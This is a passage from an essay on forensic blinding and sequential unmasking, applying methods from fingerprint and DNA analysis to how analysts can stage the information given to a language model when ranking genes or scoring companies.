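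Sikorski and Gebharter argue that the criminalist's paradox is a counterexample to the principle. In their case, an examiner has a print too poor to support an identification, but she knows that DNA recovered from the same print implicates the suspect. The principle requires her to use the DNA result, and doing so would make her conclusion about who left the print more reliable. But forensic scientists broadly agree that she should not use it, because the judge will hear about the DNA separately. Sikorski and Gebharter stress that the DNA evidence itself is excellent.

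The conflict arises because the examiner and the judge are answering different questions. The examiner asks whether two prints match, and the judge asks whether the defendant is guilty. Sikorski and Gebharter therefore propose two narrower versions of the principle for any well-defined procedure whose result feeds into a later judgment:

- The procedure should use all the relevant evidence that it can take as input. A fingerprint comparison can take in the shape of the ridges and the surface that held the print, but not a DNA result.
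- The procedure should use all the evidence that is *task-relevant*, meaning that it affects how likely the examined trace would be if the hypothesis were true, or if it were false. The surface is task-relevant because it can distort a print no matter who left it.

They keep the original principle for the judge, who has no fixed procedure and has to weigh everything. They also admit that the new versions are hard to apply to methods without a clearly defined input, such as interviews and case studies. Asking a model to pick the best targets from a table is probably one of these methods, because the person asking rarely specifies which background knowledge the model may use.

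A defender of the original principle could reply that it concerns what the examiner should believe, not what she should report. She could privately conclude that the suspect left the print while telling the court that the ridges alone are inconclusive. On this view, the principle still holds, and the paradox is about communication. The practical advice is much the same, but people have trouble keeping a belief out of a report, which is Thompson's reason for withholding the case information.

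The second version helps to separate two kinds of information that a name can carry. A company's industry is task-relevant because knowing that the company is a health insurer changes what its thin profit margins mean, whether or not the shares are a good investment. The existence of drugs against KRAS matters to anyone choosing a target, but it does little to explain the figures in the table. By this test, the analyst should use it in the final decision but not when reading the table. Replacing a name with a code hides both kinds of information, so it is cruder than the forensic rule.

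### A final judgment or one piece of evidence

Thompson uses the same distinction to explain why some experts should know everything about a case. A physician making the final diagnosis needs all the information, and so does a medical examiner determining a cause of death. A fingerprint examiner's role is more like that of a laboratory technician, whose result someone else will combine with other information.

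Whether an analyst should want a blinded output likewise depends on how they will use it. If the model's answer is the final judgment, no one will add the missing knowledge later, so withholding a reliable prior discards evidence. An investor who acts only on a model's credit-risk score should prefer the score from the raw earnings call, since Wu and colleagues found that it predicted downgrades better. But where the prior tends to mislead, as it did in Llama's letter-by-letter ciphers, even a final answer may be better without it.

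Independence matters when a model's output is one of several inputs to a judgment. Bank staff who have followed a company for years may learn more from a score that does not repeat the company's reputation than from one that does, even if the second is more accurate by itself. To know which score helps more, the bank would have to test how much each one improves its staff's own forecasts.

However, keeping the model's output independent can lose too much information. Suppose that hiding a gene's name also hides what the gene does, so the model gets only 2 to 1 from figures that support 5 to 1. Adding the fact about the drugs brings the analyst to 8 to 1, when the correct answer is 20 to 1. In that case, it would be better to use the unblinded output and not count the drugs again, provided the analyst knows that the model has already included them.

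### Sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists developed *sequential unmasking* to get an independent reading without permanently withholding the context. The expert receives information in stages and records a conclusion at each one. In Thompson's description of a DNA test for a sexual assault case, the analyst first examines the sample from the crime and writes down the possible genetic profiles of everyone who might have contributed to it. Next, the analyst learns the profiles of the victim and any other expected contributors, such as her husband, and works out which profiles remain possible for an unknown person. The analyst records this result before seeing the suspect's profile and comparing it.

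The method works best when an expert can describe the evidence fully before seeing what it will be compared with. It doesn't remove every bias, because experts make some judgments after they know the suspect's profile. Stevenage and Bennett discuss ways to limit later changes to a fingerprint analysis. A laboratory might let examiners add features to their original description but not delete any, or let them change only the features they had marked as uncertain.

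Someone still has to know the whole case to ask for the right tests. Curley and Munro mention a rape and homicide investigation in which detectives told a laboratory to look only for semen, so its examiners missed blood that turned out to be crucial. Thompson's solution is a case manager who talks to the police, chooses the tests and passes on only the facts an examiner needs, such as the surface that held a print. In Cuccarese's procedure, the assistant that prepares the coded files has a similar role, because it has access to the real names but does not produce the blinded ranking.

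An analyst could use the same stages with a model. The model would first rank the genes with only codes to identify them, and the software would save the ranking. The next version of the table would add what each gene does, with labels such as "enzyme, Gene 41", and the last would show the names. If a gene rose at the second stage, its function probably changed how the model interpreted the figures. If it rose only at the third, the likely cause would be its reputation or some fact specific to that gene. Each stage would need several runs, since rankings can also change by chance.

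The analyst would have to choose between one continuous session and a fresh session for each stage. In a continuous session, the model could explain its revisions, but it might also defend its first ranking or invent reasons for changing it. Fresh sessions avoid these problems and are easy to start, whereas a forensic laboratory would need a new examiner for each stage. It is unclear how well the intermediate stage would work.

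For KRAS, such a record might show that the gene ranked fifth on the figures alone, fifth again when its function was added, and first when its name was added. The analyst could then look up the KRAS drugs, note that they work only against the G12C mutation, and count that fact once when choosing which gene to test.
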